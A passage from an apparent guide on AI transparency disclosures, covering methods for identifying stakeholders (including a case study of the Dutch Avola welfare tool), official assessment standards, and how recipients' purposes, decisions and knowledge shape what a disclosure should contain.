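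These requirements affect each later step. At step 2, Norval and colleagues sorted the data obtained from real services into 16 categories, and this user would care especially about inferences and advertising. At step 3, they found that related facts, such as a run and its GPS coordinates, were often in separate files, which is a defect only if the recipient can't join them. At step 4, they joined the related facts and added short notes on how the company uses the data. At step 6, the law requires that the user be able to download and keep every file. If the stakeholder at step 1 were a regulator investigating the advertising, the map of one user's runs would be almost useless, and the regulator would want to know how the company draws inferences about all its users.

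The later steps can't correct a poor list of stakeholders, and the method doesn't explain how to make a good one. Norval and colleagues focused on individuals, partly because data protection law gives them rights and partly because other stakeholders often have more expertise. That was sensible for a demonstration, but it means the high ratings users gave the finished disclosure aren't evidence that step 1 finds the right people.

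Step 2 can still reveal some omissions. The 16 categories include private messages and social activity, which both involve people other than the account holder. An analyst who listed only the user should add the people who wrote to that user. But steps 2 and 3 start from existing disclosures, so they are little help in finding people to whom no organisation has ever disclosed anything.

### Following one decision

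An analyst can also trace one decision from data collection to the last possible appeal, listing everyone who handles it or is affected by it. This requires a description of the process and, ideally, a few real case files. Tracing the decision shows when each person encounters the system, which later helps the analyst work out what that person needs to know.

A Dutch welfare tool called Avola provides a good example. Caseworkers use it when they decide whether someone is eligible for benefits. It is a rule engine, which means that it applies conditions that people have written out from the law, and does not learn patterns from past cases. de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, worked out how a wrongful refusal could pass through the system and on to the courts:

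1. Avola checks the applicant's details against government records that are out of date. The applicant may have forgotten to update them, or the database may have a fault.
2. The caseworker trusts Avola and does not notice the error. A caseworker who disagreed might have to justify this to quality assurance staff.
3. The applicant complains. The city sends the complaint to the relevant department, which passes it to the caseworker responsible for the case. If nobody compares complaints, nobody will ask Avola's supplier, a company then called Bizzomate, to fix the fault.
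4. The applicant goes to the municipal ombudsman, who wants to know how the supplier turned the law into rules. The city's rights assessment mentions "legal tests" but does not describe them.
5. The ombudsman or a civil society group considers going to court and looks for evidence of errors. Where the rights assessment asks for error figures, the city had answered that the errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them.

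The researchers constructed this sequence from documents and interviews and did not observe it happening to anyone. It works well for finding stakeholders because it adds the people who maintain the records, the quality assurance staff and the complaints department, all of whom a role list would probably miss. It also shows that the same caseworker makes the decision and handles the complaint, so an applicant may want to know who else can look at the case.

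Tracing the path of a decision leaves out people who are not on it, such as the politicians who commissioned the tool and anyone who was entitled to benefits but gave up on the application form. An analyst can find some of them by starting earlier, when the organisation decided to acquire the system, and by also following a case that ended in approval and one that the applicant abandoned. If the system uses a trained model, the analyst also needs to trace the path from the people in the training data to the model.

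### Asking stakeholders to name others

An analyst can find stakeholders through snowball sampling, a social research technique in which each participant suggests others. The analyst asks a few known stakeholders who else deals with the system's decisions, whom people turn to when a decision goes wrong, and who would object to the system if they knew about it. The analyst then asks the people they name the same questions.

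The wording of the question matters because people know their own contacts better than they know the whole system. De Troya and colleagues used a worksheet with Avola that included two relevant questions. One was what was missing from a map of the system. The other was what else came into view through the participant's own presence on the map, such as organisations they dealt with directly. The second question is probably better for finding stakeholders, because a caseworker may not know who is missing in general but will know which debt adviser phones often.

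People can always name somebody else, so the analyst needs a rule for ending the search. A workable one is to stop when three conversations in a row, with people from different starting points, add nobody who would use the information in a new way. A debt adviser who negotiates with landlords after a refusal would restart the count, but a second tenants' charity would not, because it would use the disclosure much as the first one does. Three is a matter of judgement, and a minor system might need only two. The analyst should fix the number in advance, because it is tempting to stop just as the names become inconvenient.

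Reaching the limit shows only that these people have run out of suggestions. Organisations that know each other will name each other, but none of them may know a claimant who has no adviser and speaks little of the local language. City staff may also prefer not to mention their critics. It helps to start one chain of conversations far from the discloser, for example at a food bank. When the chain reaches claimants, the charity or food bank should pass on an invitation and let the claimants reply themselves, because whether someone receives benefits is private.

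### Mapping the system with outsiders

The most demanding method is participatory system mapping, in which people with different connections to a system draw its parts and the links between them. The analyst supplies a rough draft, and participants correct it and add to it. Their additions reveal people and organisations the discloser had not considered.

The Avola study is a detailed recent example. Researchers from TU Delft worked with a Dutch city, which they gave a pseudonym. The city's public register listed 18 algorithmic systems in use and two retired ones, and it labelled Avola high risk. The researchers wanted to know how much the register revealed about the tool and how the city governed it, and whether outsiders could improve an analysis of what might go wrong.

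Eight people took part. Four worked for the city, three of them in algorithm governance. The fourth was Avola's product owner, who commissions and manages work on the tool. Two were researchers at the municipal ombudsman, an office that mediates between residents and the city. The other two were a legal adviser at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and a policy adviser at the Open State Foundation, both civil society organisations.

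The study had five stages:

1. The researchers interviewed the four city staff.
2. They drafted a map from the register entry, the interviews and internal documents.
3. The ombudsman and civil society staff discussed what they expected from the register and how to improve it.
4. Six participants corrected the draft map in two three-hour workshops, one for two of the city's staff and one for the four outsiders. They spent 40 minutes working alone with the map and an 11-question worksheet, and another 40 minutes comparing and adding to their maps.
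5. The researchers merged the six maps and used the result in a safety analysis.

The safety analysis used System-Theoretic Process Analysis, an engineering method. The analyst identifies the losses to prevent, models who controls whom and what feedback they receive, looks for actions that would be unsafe, and writes scenarios in which those actions lead to a loss. The sequence of events in the wrongful refusal came from this analysis.

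The three groups made quite different additions. Civil society staff added places to complain besides the city's own procedure, which the register already mentioned: the Dutch data protection authority, the civil courts, the ombudsman and the routes available under the EU AI Act. They also asked who had taken part in the city's risk assessments, whether the assessments applied to the current version of Avola, and who held the supplier to account. They thought a freedom of information request, another route in the register, would be too difficult for most residents and was more likely to be used by journalists, academics and organisations like their own.

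City staff added that the aldermen commission both Avola and the register, rely on the risk assessments when deciding whether to approve a system, and report to the city council. They placed the interior ministry and the two houses of parliament above the council. An outsider can therefore raise a problem with the city's register with the aldermen or the council, but has to take a problem with the national register above the city level.

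The ombudsman's staff added the least to the map, contributing only youth support organisations and counsellors. They otherwise used it to ask questions, such as whether residents could tell which of their data the city was using. One said the meeting between resident and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map, and the other said the ombudsman's work concerned the human interest more than the system. Their additions were still valuable, because a struggling resident might ask youth workers or counsellors for help, and no one else had put them on the map.

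The workshops had only two people from each group, so it is impossible to tell how much of this came from their jobs and how much from their personalities. Still, the differences are large enough to suggest that a discloser that invites only its own staff will learn a lot about the chain of command but much less about where people go for help.

The analysis also lists "Register lacks a well-defined audience" as a safety hazard, which de Troya and colleagues connect to a resident being unable to contest Avola through the complaints procedure. The national register names its readers (citizens, their advocates, the media and supervisors), but a single entry has to serve all of them. Nobody in the study tried to make a complaint using the register, so the link between this hazard and a failed complaint is the researchers' inference. The inference is reasonable, and auditors in Rotterdam had also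 found it unclear whom that city's register was meant to inform.

Neither residents who had applied for benefits nor Avola's developers took part. De Troya and colleagues say they omitted the developers because the study was mainly about the register. This is not very convincing, because the safety analysis also covers the tool. One scenario depends on what the supplier does with incident reports, and a participant couldn't tell from the register what those reports contained. A developer could probably have answered that quickly. The researchers acknowledge that the supplier may test Avola rigorously without the city having recorded it.

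Their case for leaving out residents is stronger. People can recognise that a decision has harmed them without technical or legal knowledge, but they often need such knowledge to seek redress, and ombudsmen and civil society groups already provide that knowledge. Choosing participants for their expertise also avoided asking people on benefits to spend an afternoon correcting a diagram of municipal governance. But the ombudsman's staff, who deal with residents' disputes, said that the map did not capture the human side of their work, so the method was least suited to the participants closest to residents. A few interviews with refused applicants, perhaps arranged through the ombudsman, would have complemented the workshop better than adding places to it.

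No caseworkers took part either, although the wrongful refusal scenario depends on how they behave under pressure. A discloser that repeats the exercise should include at least one person who uses the tool every day.

Mapping takes a lot of time and goodwill, so it probably makes sense only for systems with serious effects. Teams that want a smaller exercise can use the templates in The Turing Way's *Stakeholder Mapping & Systems Thinking Workshops for AI Practitioners*, a two-part course that combines a stakeholder list with a map of the system.

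### Official guidance in 2025 and 2026

Most current guidance on identifying stakeholders is for people carrying out impact assessments or public engagement. A discloser can borrow much of it.

The Alan Turing Institute's *Stakeholder Engagement Process Activity Booklet* (2025), which came out of the institute's work with the UK Ministry of Justice, guides a team through identifying a system's stakeholders. The team describes the system, considers its possible effects, and then answers questions including who is already interested in the system, whom it is most likely to affect, who most needs its benefits, who has the most and least power, and whose rights are at stake. Team members next consider how their own backgrounds might limit whom they notice, which the booklet calls a positionality reflection. Finally, they choose how far to involve each group, on a scale from informing to consulting,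 partnering and empowering.

The reflection is an unusual and useful step, because a team in which nobody has ever claimed benefits may not think of the food bank. It can reveal a gap in the team's knowledge, but the team will usually have to ask someone else to fill it. The scale also shows that publishing a disclosure only informs people, which the Alan Turing Institute rates as giving them little agency. The discloser can still consult them, or involve them further, when deciding what to include.

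The international standard ISO/IEC 42005, *AI system impact assessment* (May 2025), covers impact assessments for AI systems in any organisation. It calls stakeholders "interested parties" and has separate headings for those directly affected and for other relevant ones. The definition in its final draft includes anyone who *perceives* that a decision or activity affects them. This is useful to disclosers because a claimant who wrongly believes that an algorithm refused them will still ask about it, and the city should be ready to answer that it did not use one.

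The final draft also recommends making someone responsible for contacting the interested parties who can contribute to the assessment. Its examples are research, marketing, security and legal staff, and labour representatives. Nearly all of them work for the organisation, so a team that relied on these examples would identify few stakeholders outside it.

HUDERIA is the Council of Europe's method for assessing the effects of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe's AI committee adopted it in November 2024 as non-binding guidance, and the *HUDERIA Model* (2026) announces the approval of further resources for analysing a system's context. According to the OECD, HUDERIA's stages include preliminary scoping, analysis of risk factors, stakeholder engagement, detailed assessment and planning of mitigations. As in the Turing process, risk analysis comes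 before stakeholder engagement. This similarity is weak evidence that the order is right, because HUDERIA grew out of a proposal by the Alan Turing Institute.

A team that derives its stakeholders from the harms it has thought of will miss the people whom an unexpected harm would affect. HEAT, a toolkit for developers working under the EU AI Act, partly addresses this problem. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) explains that when developers are considering a system's consequences, the toolkit prompts them to turn to its stakeholder part and bring in marginalised and vulnerable groups to help identify those consequences. It also encourages developers to pay outsiders for their time.

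These guides define "direct stakeholders" differently. HEAT includes the people a system makes decisions about. De Troya and colleagues use the term for the city's staff, and Friedman and colleagues use it only for those who interact with the system or its output. When combining the guides, naming the group, for example "refused claimants", is safer than writing "direct stakeholders".

The ISO/IEC standard *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) is useful once there is a list of stakeholders. It describes the items of information that an organisation might provide about a system and relates them to the objectives of different stakeholders.

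Organisations don't always involve the stakeholders they identify. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) reports a survey in which 58% of respondents had involved typical end-users in their work. Although 32% said that their system affected people who did not use it, only 11% had involved any such people. At least a fifth of respondents therefore knew about these stakeholders and left them out, and a better method of identifying stakeholders would not have prevented this. The gap may be smaller for disclosures, because writing a disclosure for people is less work than involving them in development.

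Most of the guides recommend revisiting the list of stakeholders. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Sustainability in Practice Part Two* (2024) schedules one stakeholder impact assessment during design and another during deployment. ISO/IEC's final draft lists reasons to reassess a system, including changes in its users, its data, the law, where the organisation operates and the interested parties. Another company, CIPHIX, has since acquired Avola's supplier, so a resident or ombudsman with a question about the rules may now need an answer from a different firm, even if nobody has changed the software.

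## What recipients will do with the information

Once a discloser knows who its recipients are, it has to work out what to tell them, starting with each recipient's purpose. A purpose is what the recipient intends to do with the information, such as appeal a decision or open an investigation. It creates information needs, which are the questions the recipient must have answered to carry out that purpose.

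Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan, partly because of an AI system's score. The applicant can appeal, apply again later, try another bank or give up. The choice depends on whether the bank made a mistake and, if it didn't, whether the applicant can change whatever counted against them. An applicant who decides to appeal also needs to know where to send the appeal, by what date and with what evidence. An analyst can work out any recipient's information needs in the same way, by listing the actions open to the recipient, then asking which facts would make one action better than another and what the recipient would need to know to carry out the chosen action.

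The recipient's purpose also determines what counts as an answer. Anyone the bank turns down may ask why. An applicant who wants to appeal needs to see the facts the bank recorded, so that they can check them, while one who wants to apply again needs to know what would have to change, even if every recorded fact is correct. An analyst who writes down only "reasons for refusal" hasn't decided which of these the bank should provide.

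### From goals to questions

The stakeholder-first approach of Bell and colleagues has four steps. The designer identifies the stakeholder, then the stakeholder's goal, then the purpose of the explanation, and then chooses a technical method for producing it. In their loan example, the goal is recourse against a refusal, and the purpose is to explain why the bank rejected the loan. Their "goal" is roughly a recipient's purpose, meaning what the recipient intends to do, and their "purpose" is closer to an information need. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* uses similar categories of goals, objectives and tasks.

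They sort goals into six categories. The question after each definition is an invented one about the bank's system.

- **Validity** means checking that the system is well built and reliable. An auditor might ask whether the score still predicts repayment for recent borrowers.
- **Trust** means knowing how often the system is right, and in which cases. A loan officer might ask which kinds of applicant it often misjudges.
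- **Fairness** means making sure that the system treats people fairly. A regulator might ask whether the bank refuses women more often than men with similar finances.
- **Privacy** means making sure that the system respects people's personal data. An applicant might ask whether the bank looked at their card purchases.
- **Learning and support** means satisfying curiosity, or understanding how the system supports a recommendation. A loan officer might ask which facts raised one applicant's risk.
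- **Recourse** means being able to act against an outcome. A refused applicant might ask which recorded facts led to the refusal.

The categories make a good checklist, but most are too broad to write a disclosure from. A regulator concerned with fairness could compare refusal rates across the whole bank, while an applicant with the same concern could ask about one neighbour who got a loan. Bell and colleagues suggest narrowing a goal by scope. Policymakers and compliance officers tend to care about the system as a whole, while people who use its output or are affected by it are likely to want an explanation of their own cases.

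Trust needs particular care because it may be the discloser's goal and not the recipient's. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed designers of AI products for *Questioning the AI* and found that product teams often worried about users trusting a system too little and hoped explanations would improve adoption. A loan officer, by contrast, would use a disclosure to decide when to rely on the score, and a good disclosure might lead the officer to rely on the score less. Bell and colleagues allow for this in one of their examples, a person who learns that they *don't* trust the system.

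### The question bank

To get from goals to questions, Bell and colleagues use the XAI (explainable AI) Question Bank, a list of typical questions people ask about AI systems. Liao and colleagues built the list by working out which questions existing techniques for explaining models could answer, then asking 20 designers and other product staff at IBM what their users wanted to know. A later paper, *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021), matches each category of question to the content that would answer it. The table gives the nine main categories, with invented questions about the bank's system.

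| Category | Example question | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What data did the developers train it on? | The data's source, size, coverage and likely biases |
| Output | What does a score of 610 mean for my decision? | What the system produces and how to use it |
| Performance | How often is it wrong? | Accuracy figures, uncertainty, known limits |
| How | How does it score people in general? | The main factors or rules in the model |
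| Why | Why did I get this score? | The facts that determined it, or similar cases |
| Why not | Why didn't I get a higher score? | The facts that stood in the way |
| What if | What if I asked for a smaller loan? | The score after that change |
| How to be that | What would I have to change to get the loan? | Changes that would alter the result |
| How to still be this | How far could my income fall before I lost the offer? | The range in which the result stays the same |

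The categories help an analyst separate questions that sound alike. The applicant who wants to appeal is asking a "why" question, and the one who wants to reapply is asking a "how to be that" question.

Because Liao and colleagues started with techniques, the categories mostly cover what current techniques can answer. The IBM interviews produced 170 user questions, and 46 of them didn't fit any of the nine categories. Some of these were specific to one product. Others were about how the system would change over time, what its technical terms meant, or what had happened to other users. All the interviewees worked for one company and reported what they thought users wanted.

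Studies of users themselves found further gaps. In *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) watched 12 art historians search museum images with an AI tool and added 11 questions to the bank, including a frequent one about who was responsible for the system. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) let 24 people question a researcher about either an employment prediction system or a health wristband before deciding whether someone should adopt it. Those who thought the system risky asked about the intentions behind it, while those who saw little risk asked how it worked. The bank's nine categories also don't cover how to appeal. The bank seems best suited to staff who use a system's output in their work. For affected people, an analyst should add questions about responsibility, intentions and redress.

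It also helps to ask people why they want to know. Liao, Pribić and colleagues did this with nine doctors and research nurses who were considering a system that predicts unplanned hospital stays. The participants came up with 54 questions. One asked about the demographics and medical conditions of the patients in the training data because she wanted to know when to rely on the prediction and when to rely on her own experience. Her question was therefore closer to "For which patients is this unreliable?", which a table of demographics would answer only indirectly.

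The IBM staff gave a similar reason for ranking performance questions low. Some doubted that a small difference in accuracy would change what users did, since users would have to check the output anyway. Many thought users needed to know whether the performance was good enough for a particular task.

### How recipients change what the discloser does

Recipients who act on a disclosure can also give the discloser a reason to improve the system. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, studied 18 disclosure policies, on subjects ranging from food labels to company accounts, and described how the successful ones work as an "action cycle":

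1. The discloser provides the information.
2. Users notice it, understand it and weigh it against what they want.
3. They act differently, for example by buying from someone else.
4. The discloser notices and works out what this means for its interests.
5. The discloser changes its products or practices.

Restaurant grades in Los Angeles County are a clear example of successful disclosure. In 1997 the county began requiring restaurants to display an inspector's grade of A, B or C in the front window. Diners could see the grade while choosing where to eat, and restaurants with poor grades lost business. *From Food to Finance* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2005) reports research suggesting that hygiene then improved and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illnesses.

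A disclosure can change behaviour without achieving its aim. Fung and colleagues imagine shoppers who read nutrition labels and switch to cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat. The labels would have changed what the shoppers buy without reducing heart disease. Fung and colleagues call a policy effective only if the discloser's response significantly advances the policy's aim.

People are more likely to use information that helps them get something they want, that they can understand, and that reaches them when and where they make the decision. US rules on chemical hazards at work had little impact partly because workers found it daunting to change jobs or persuade managers to use other chemicals. Notices of plant closures arrive too late to affect the company's decision, as Paul Starr points out in a book review for The American Prospect.

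Many AI disclosures face the same difficulty as the chemical labels. A housing benefit claimant who learns that the city's system makes many errors can't take the claim to another city. Murray-Rust and colleagues list other ways people can act on what they learn. A regulator or court may be able to force a change, or the organisation may have a reputation to protect. People may also have some control over how the service classifies them, or a part in designing it. If a recipient can't use any of these, the analyst should look for someone else who can use the information. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about online advertising. The book finds little evidence that information steers people towards decisions in their own interests, but argues that transparency rules can still help data protection authorities and lawmakers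 control the industry.

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* is a better guide than the action cycle to how courts, regulators and ombudsmen will use a disclosure, because these bodies respond by judging the discloser rather than by taking their business elsewhere. They need information at each stage of the process it describes, from explanation through questioning and judgement to consequences.

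The discloser first gives the forum data about its performance, its procedures or the outcomes, and often has to justify itself after a failure (Bovens, 2005). The bank's regulator, for example, might receive refusal rates and error rates. To judge those figures, the regulator needs to know what standard the bank was supposed to meet, and it needs someone at the bank who can answer further questions. It also has to know whether the bank or the system's vendor could have fixed the fault, so that it imposes consequences on the right organisation. A published page of statistics provides only the figures. The analyst should also list a contact and the records that person will need to answer questions.

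### Testing whether information is worth including

Purposes usually produce more questions than a disclosure can answer. Decision theory offers a way of choosing between them, called the value of information. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply it to explanations of AI systems. They treat an explanation as valuable to the extent that it improves someone's expected result on a specific decision. In simplified form:

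value of information = E[max E(payoff | information)] − max E(payoff)

E is the expected (average) value, and max means that the person picks the best available action. The first term is the average result when the person chooses after seeing the information. The second is the result of the best choice without it.

In a hypothetical case, a refused loan applicant can appeal at a cost of €100 in fees and time. The applicant gains €2,000 from the appeal if the refusal was based on a data error and nothing otherwise. The chance of such an error is 4%.

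- Without information, an appeal is worth 0.04 × 2,000 − 100 = −€20. The applicant doesn't appeal, and ends up with nothing.
- If a disclosure reveals whether there is an error, the applicant appeals only when there is one, and gains 2,000 − 100 = €1,900. The disclosure is worth 0.04 × 1,900 = €76.
- If the bank publishes an overall accuracy figure that leaves the chance of an error at 4%, the applicant still doesn't appeal. The figure is worth €0.

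The accuracy figure doesn't change what this applicant does, even if it is correct and cost the bank a lot to produce. *A Calculus of Discernment* (2026) sums up the principle as "value is decision-change, not truth" and gives a similar worked example.

Breaking down the error rate by group could help. The applicant should appeal if the chance of an error exceeds 5%, because 5% of €2,000 is €100, the cost of the appeal. Suppose a quarter of refused applicants are self-employed, and data errors cause 10% of their refusals but only 2% of everyone else's. The average is still 4%, but a self-employed applicant who learns the separate rates should appeal, with an expected gain of 0.10 × 2,000 − 100 = €100. Averaged over all refused applicants, the breakdown is worth €25 per person.

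The bank's regulator has to decide whether to open an investigation, which would cost €150,000 and gain €1,000,000 if the fault is systemic. The chance of that is 10%, so without more information an investigation is worth 0.1 × 1,000,000 − 150,000 = −€50,000, and the regulator doesn't open one. Error rates that settle whether the fault is systemic are worth 0.1 × 850,000 = €85,000, because the regulator would then investigate only if it is, for a net gain of €850,000. The details of one applicant's file, which are worth €76 to the applicant, would barely change the regulator's estimate. The test compares items of information for a single recipient, so the larger sum doesn't mean that the regulator should take priority over the applicant.

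An analyst will rarely know the real costs and probabilities, but rough guesses are often enough to rank the items. If the chance of an error were 6%, the applicant would appeal even without information and could expect to gain €20. Knowing whether there was an error would then be worth 0.06 × 1,900 − 20 = €94, because it would spare the other 94% of applicants a pointless appeal. An accuracy figure that left the chance at 6% would still be worth nothing. Often the analyst can skip the arithmetic and ask which possible answers would change what the recipient does.

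### Ideal and actual recipients

The calculation assumes that recipients draw all the right conclusions from what they read. Guo and colleagues therefore distinguish the most anyone could gain from the available information, the part of that gain people don't already achieve unaided, and how much their results change when they receive an explanation.

An explanation computed only from a case's data and the model's prediction provably adds nothing for a perfect reasoner who already has both. Among real people who have both, such as a loan officer with the full file, it can help only those who would otherwise miss something in the data. A refused applicant normally sees neither the bank's data nor the prediction, so even a simple explanation may contain new facts.

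Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments to see how the quantities differ in practice. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, and highlighting the words that mattered most to the model raised their accuracy by about 10 percentage points. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. People were poor at spotting fake reviews unaided, so they had much more to gain. However, highlighting *random* words in hotel reviews also raised accuracy by 7 points, which suggests much of the improvement didn't come from the content of the explanation.

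Guo and colleagues recommend first testing how people decide without an explanation, then choosing an explanation that adds the information they lack. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) defines a measure of how much value a piece of information adds beyond what a person's decisions already reflect. A discloser could similarly ask a few recipients what they would do now, before adding anything to the disclosure.

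More information can also make decisions worse. *Less Rational, More Transparent* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which revealing more reduces the expected payoff of a recipient who sometimes makes mistakes. Guo and colleagues also cite a review of 370 studies, which found that explanations did not significantly improve the decisions people made with AI. Most refused applicants are in a different position, because they are deciding how to respond to someone else's decision. Still, the review is a good reason not to assume that an explanation helps.

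### Do people need only what could change their decisions?

Taken strictly, the value-of-information test would limit a disclosure to information that could change a recipient's decision. This would keep disclosures short but leave out some things that people can reasonably expect to hear.

Suppose a hospital's triage system gives a patient low priority and the patient dies. His widow doesn't plan to complain or sue, and nothing she will do depends on why it happened, so an explanation has no value to her if we judge it by what she will do with it. Most people would still think the hospital owes her one, because respecting people includes giving them reasons for how an institution has treated them or their family. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) quotes a related argument that people cannot be sure a system treats them non-arbitrarily if they can't understand its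 logic. Some of the IBM designers also saw explanation as an ethical responsibility.

It is better to treat respect as a separate reason for disclosure than to defend the test by counting a choice such as whether to forgive the hospital as a decision the widow has to make. If every change of attitude counts as a decision, the test hardly excludes anything. Respect requires fairly little disclosure. The hospital should tell the widow that it used an AI system and give her the main reasons for the low priority, but respect alone doesn't require it to send her the validation study.

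A disclosure can also work through deterrence, without changing any recipient's decision. Starr notes that organisations sometimes fix a problem merely because they anticipate bad publicity or lost revenue. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* adds that disclosure gives them an incentive to understand and validate their own systems.

The test can badly undervalue a disclosure of this kind. In the constructed example, suppose that banks fix their systems because they know they will have to report error rates, and the chance of a systemic fault falls from 10% to 2%. The value of the error rates to the regulator then falls from €85,000 to 0.02 × 850,000 = €17,000, so the disclosure seems less valuable because it worked. The analyst can correct for this by using a bank that never had to report as the baseline and counting the faults prevented. Deterrence still depends largely on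 somebody being ready to act on bad figures, since a bank has little to fear from publishing a high error rate if no regulator, journalist or customer would respond.

Uses that nobody foresaw are harder to accommodate. The US Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 required banks to publish information about their lending. Fung and colleagues recount that early data suggested discrimination, and that Congress then passed a law allowing regulators to consider the data when banks asked to merge. An analyst listing known purposes in 1975 would have missed this use. Unforeseen uses can also be harmful. Public registers of sex offenders' addresses were intended to help residents stay watchful, but some people used them to carry out vigilante attacks.

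General open-records laws handle unforeseen uses better than a disclosure written for particular readers. As *Targeted Transparency* (2022) explains, these laws cover all government records and don't favor especially useful information or easily understood formats. People can therefore ask for records that no official would have thought to publish, though they may struggle to make sense of them. A discloser can combine the two approaches if it uses the value-of-information test to choose what to give each recipient, but also keeps the underlying records and lets people request them, subject to legal limits. Requests can reveal new uses, so if several debt advisers ask for the same record, the analyst should find out what they use it for and add that purpose to the list.

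## What recipients know and what they say they need

A fact that could change someone's decision is no use to them if they can't understand it. A table of error rates by group would help an investigator at an equality regulator, but the job applicant whose complaint prompted the investigation might not understand it. The analyst has to find out what recipients already know as well as what they need. The obvious way is to ask them, as researchers have done with people ranging from software developers to retirees. The answers are useful but incomplete, partly because people rarely ask for information they don't know exists.

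### Three kinds of knowledge in three contexts

Many researchers place the readers of AI explanations on a scale from novice to expert. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Harini Suresh, Steven Gomez, Kevin Nam and Arvind Satyanarayan replace the scale with two questions: what kind of knowledge does a person have, and what is it about? They distinguish three kinds:

- **Formal** knowledge is theory that people learn from textbooks and long study.
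- **Instrumental** knowledge is the ability to apply theory, which people gain by practising with tools.
- **Personal** knowledge comes from a person's own life and includes memories, values and tricks of the trade.

Each kind can concern machine learning, the data domain or the milieu. The data domain is the field the data describes, such as medicine or hiring. The milieu is the setting in which someone encounters the system, from the physical place to wider social conditions such as discrimination.

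This gives nine cells, which the table fills in for two people in an invented case. An AI screening tool has rejected a blind woman's application for an accounting job, and an investigator at an equality regulator is looking into her complaint.

| Knowledge | The applicant | The investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, formal | None | Learned about error rates in a statistics course |
| Machine learning, instrumental | None | Can run standard tests on a table of hiring outcomes |
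| Machine learning, personal | None | Remembers which test results vendors tend to leave out |
| Hiring, formal | Has accounting qualifications and knows what the job requires | Has read research on which selection tests predict performance |
| Hiring, instrumental | Can write a CV and fill in online forms with a screen reader | Can check an employer's records against its stated criteria |
| Hiring, personal | Remembers rejections that arrived within minutes | Has handled similar complaints |
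| Milieu, formal | Knows little discrimination law | Knows discrimination law well |
| Milieu, instrumental | Uses ChatGPT and expects hiring software to behave like it | Knows how to make an employer hand over documents |
| Milieu, personal | Knows how employers treat blind applicants | Has never applied for a job as a blind person |

Recent interviews support some of the applicant's entries. In *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026), job seekers described what they took to be instant rejections by AI, and one believed that such systems go only by "certain rules, certain keywords". *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026) reports that employers' wording and familiarity with chatbots helped shape applicants' expectations of AI interviews. Some expected a responsive, personal conversation and were disappointed.

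These entries affect what the employer should disclose. If the next stage is an automated interview with fixed questions, the employer should say so, because an applicant who uses ChatGPT may expect the software to adapt to her answers. The applicant also knows her own CV well, so if the employer shows her the text the tool extracted from it, she can see immediately whether the tool left out a qualification.

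The applicant knows things the investigator doesn't, and she can use facts, such as the extracted text, that might be of little use to the investigator. A discloser who ranked the two on a scale from novice to expert would place the investigator well above her, and might wrongly conclude that she needs a simplified version of the investigator's document.

The boundaries between the cells are not sharp. Suresh and colleagues found personal knowledge the hardest kind to define, partly because it crosses contexts. A loan applicant's experience with banks, for example, could belong to the data domain or the milieu. The analyst's choice of cell doesn't matter much, since the table is mainly useful for prompting questions the analyst would otherwise forget to ask.

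### Goals, objectives and tasks

The other half of the framework describes needs, and keeps them separate from knowledge. At the top are two long-term goals, understanding the model and trusting it, which are too broad to guide a disclosure. Below them are seven objectives, which are close to what a discloser would call a recipient's purpose:

- improve the system or correct its mistakes;
- check that it complies with laws or standards;
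- decide how to act on its output;
- justify an action based on its output;
- find out how it uses one's data;
- learn about the field it deals with;
- contest a decision.

The bottom level consists of five tasks people carry out to meet these objectives: judging whether a particular prediction is reliable; looking for mistaken, discriminatory or arbitrary behaviour; finding out what information the model uses; working out how much each factor matters; and learning the model's strengths and limits.

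One task can serve several objectives. The rejected applicant might look for signs of discrimination to contest the decision, while a recruiter might look for them to decide how far to rely on the tool's ranking. The applicant needs evidence about her own case and applicants like her, while the recruiter needs to know which candidates the tool tends to underrate.

To see whether these categories covered existing research, Suresh and colleagues coded 58 papers on making machine learning interpretable. Every category appeared in more than one paper. Improving the system and justifying actions each appeared in 21 papers, while contesting a decision appeared in seven and finding out how a system uses one's data in six. A list of needs taken from this literature will therefore cover developers well but include little for rejected applicants.

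Some papers also mentioned persuading the user. Suresh and colleagues left this out because the company imposes that need on the user, and a discloser should probably leave it out too.

The coding shows that the framework can describe what researchers write about. Suresh and colleagues did not test whether disclosers who use it choose better content, and they call some of its benefits speculative.

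### Whether a role is enough

Suresh and colleagues argue that neither a person's role nor their expertise determines what they need. Some roles are too broad. A "consumer" of a medical model could be a doctor or a patient, who would need different explanations. Needs also change faster than roles, so someone who has used a system for a year will ask different questions than in their first week.

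Level of expertise is also an unreliable guide to what people need. Developers often want detailed information so that they can fix a model, but people without technical training may be the first to notice its mistakes, because they live with the consequences. Lawyers, judges and activists may want to contest a decision just as much as the person it affects.

Schmude and colleagues provide some evidence for this view. One group of participants asked about the employment prediction system and another about the health wristband. Both groups consisted of professionals who might use the system and people it might assess. Yet the employment system drew 28 of the 31 questions about which personal characteristics a system considered, and the wristband drew 30 of the 31 about practical operation, such as charging and waterproofing. With only 12 people in each group, individual differences could explain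 some of this very large gap, but the participants' roles alone would not have predicted it.

Roles still help predict what recipients say they need. *Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain* (Balayn, Corti and colleagues, 2024) found that developers, researchers and quality assessors often wanted technical details for choosing or debugging a model, while product managers and user experience staff emphasised what to tell customers. Balayn and colleagues attribute such patterns to prior knowledge and networks of collaborators as well as to roles.

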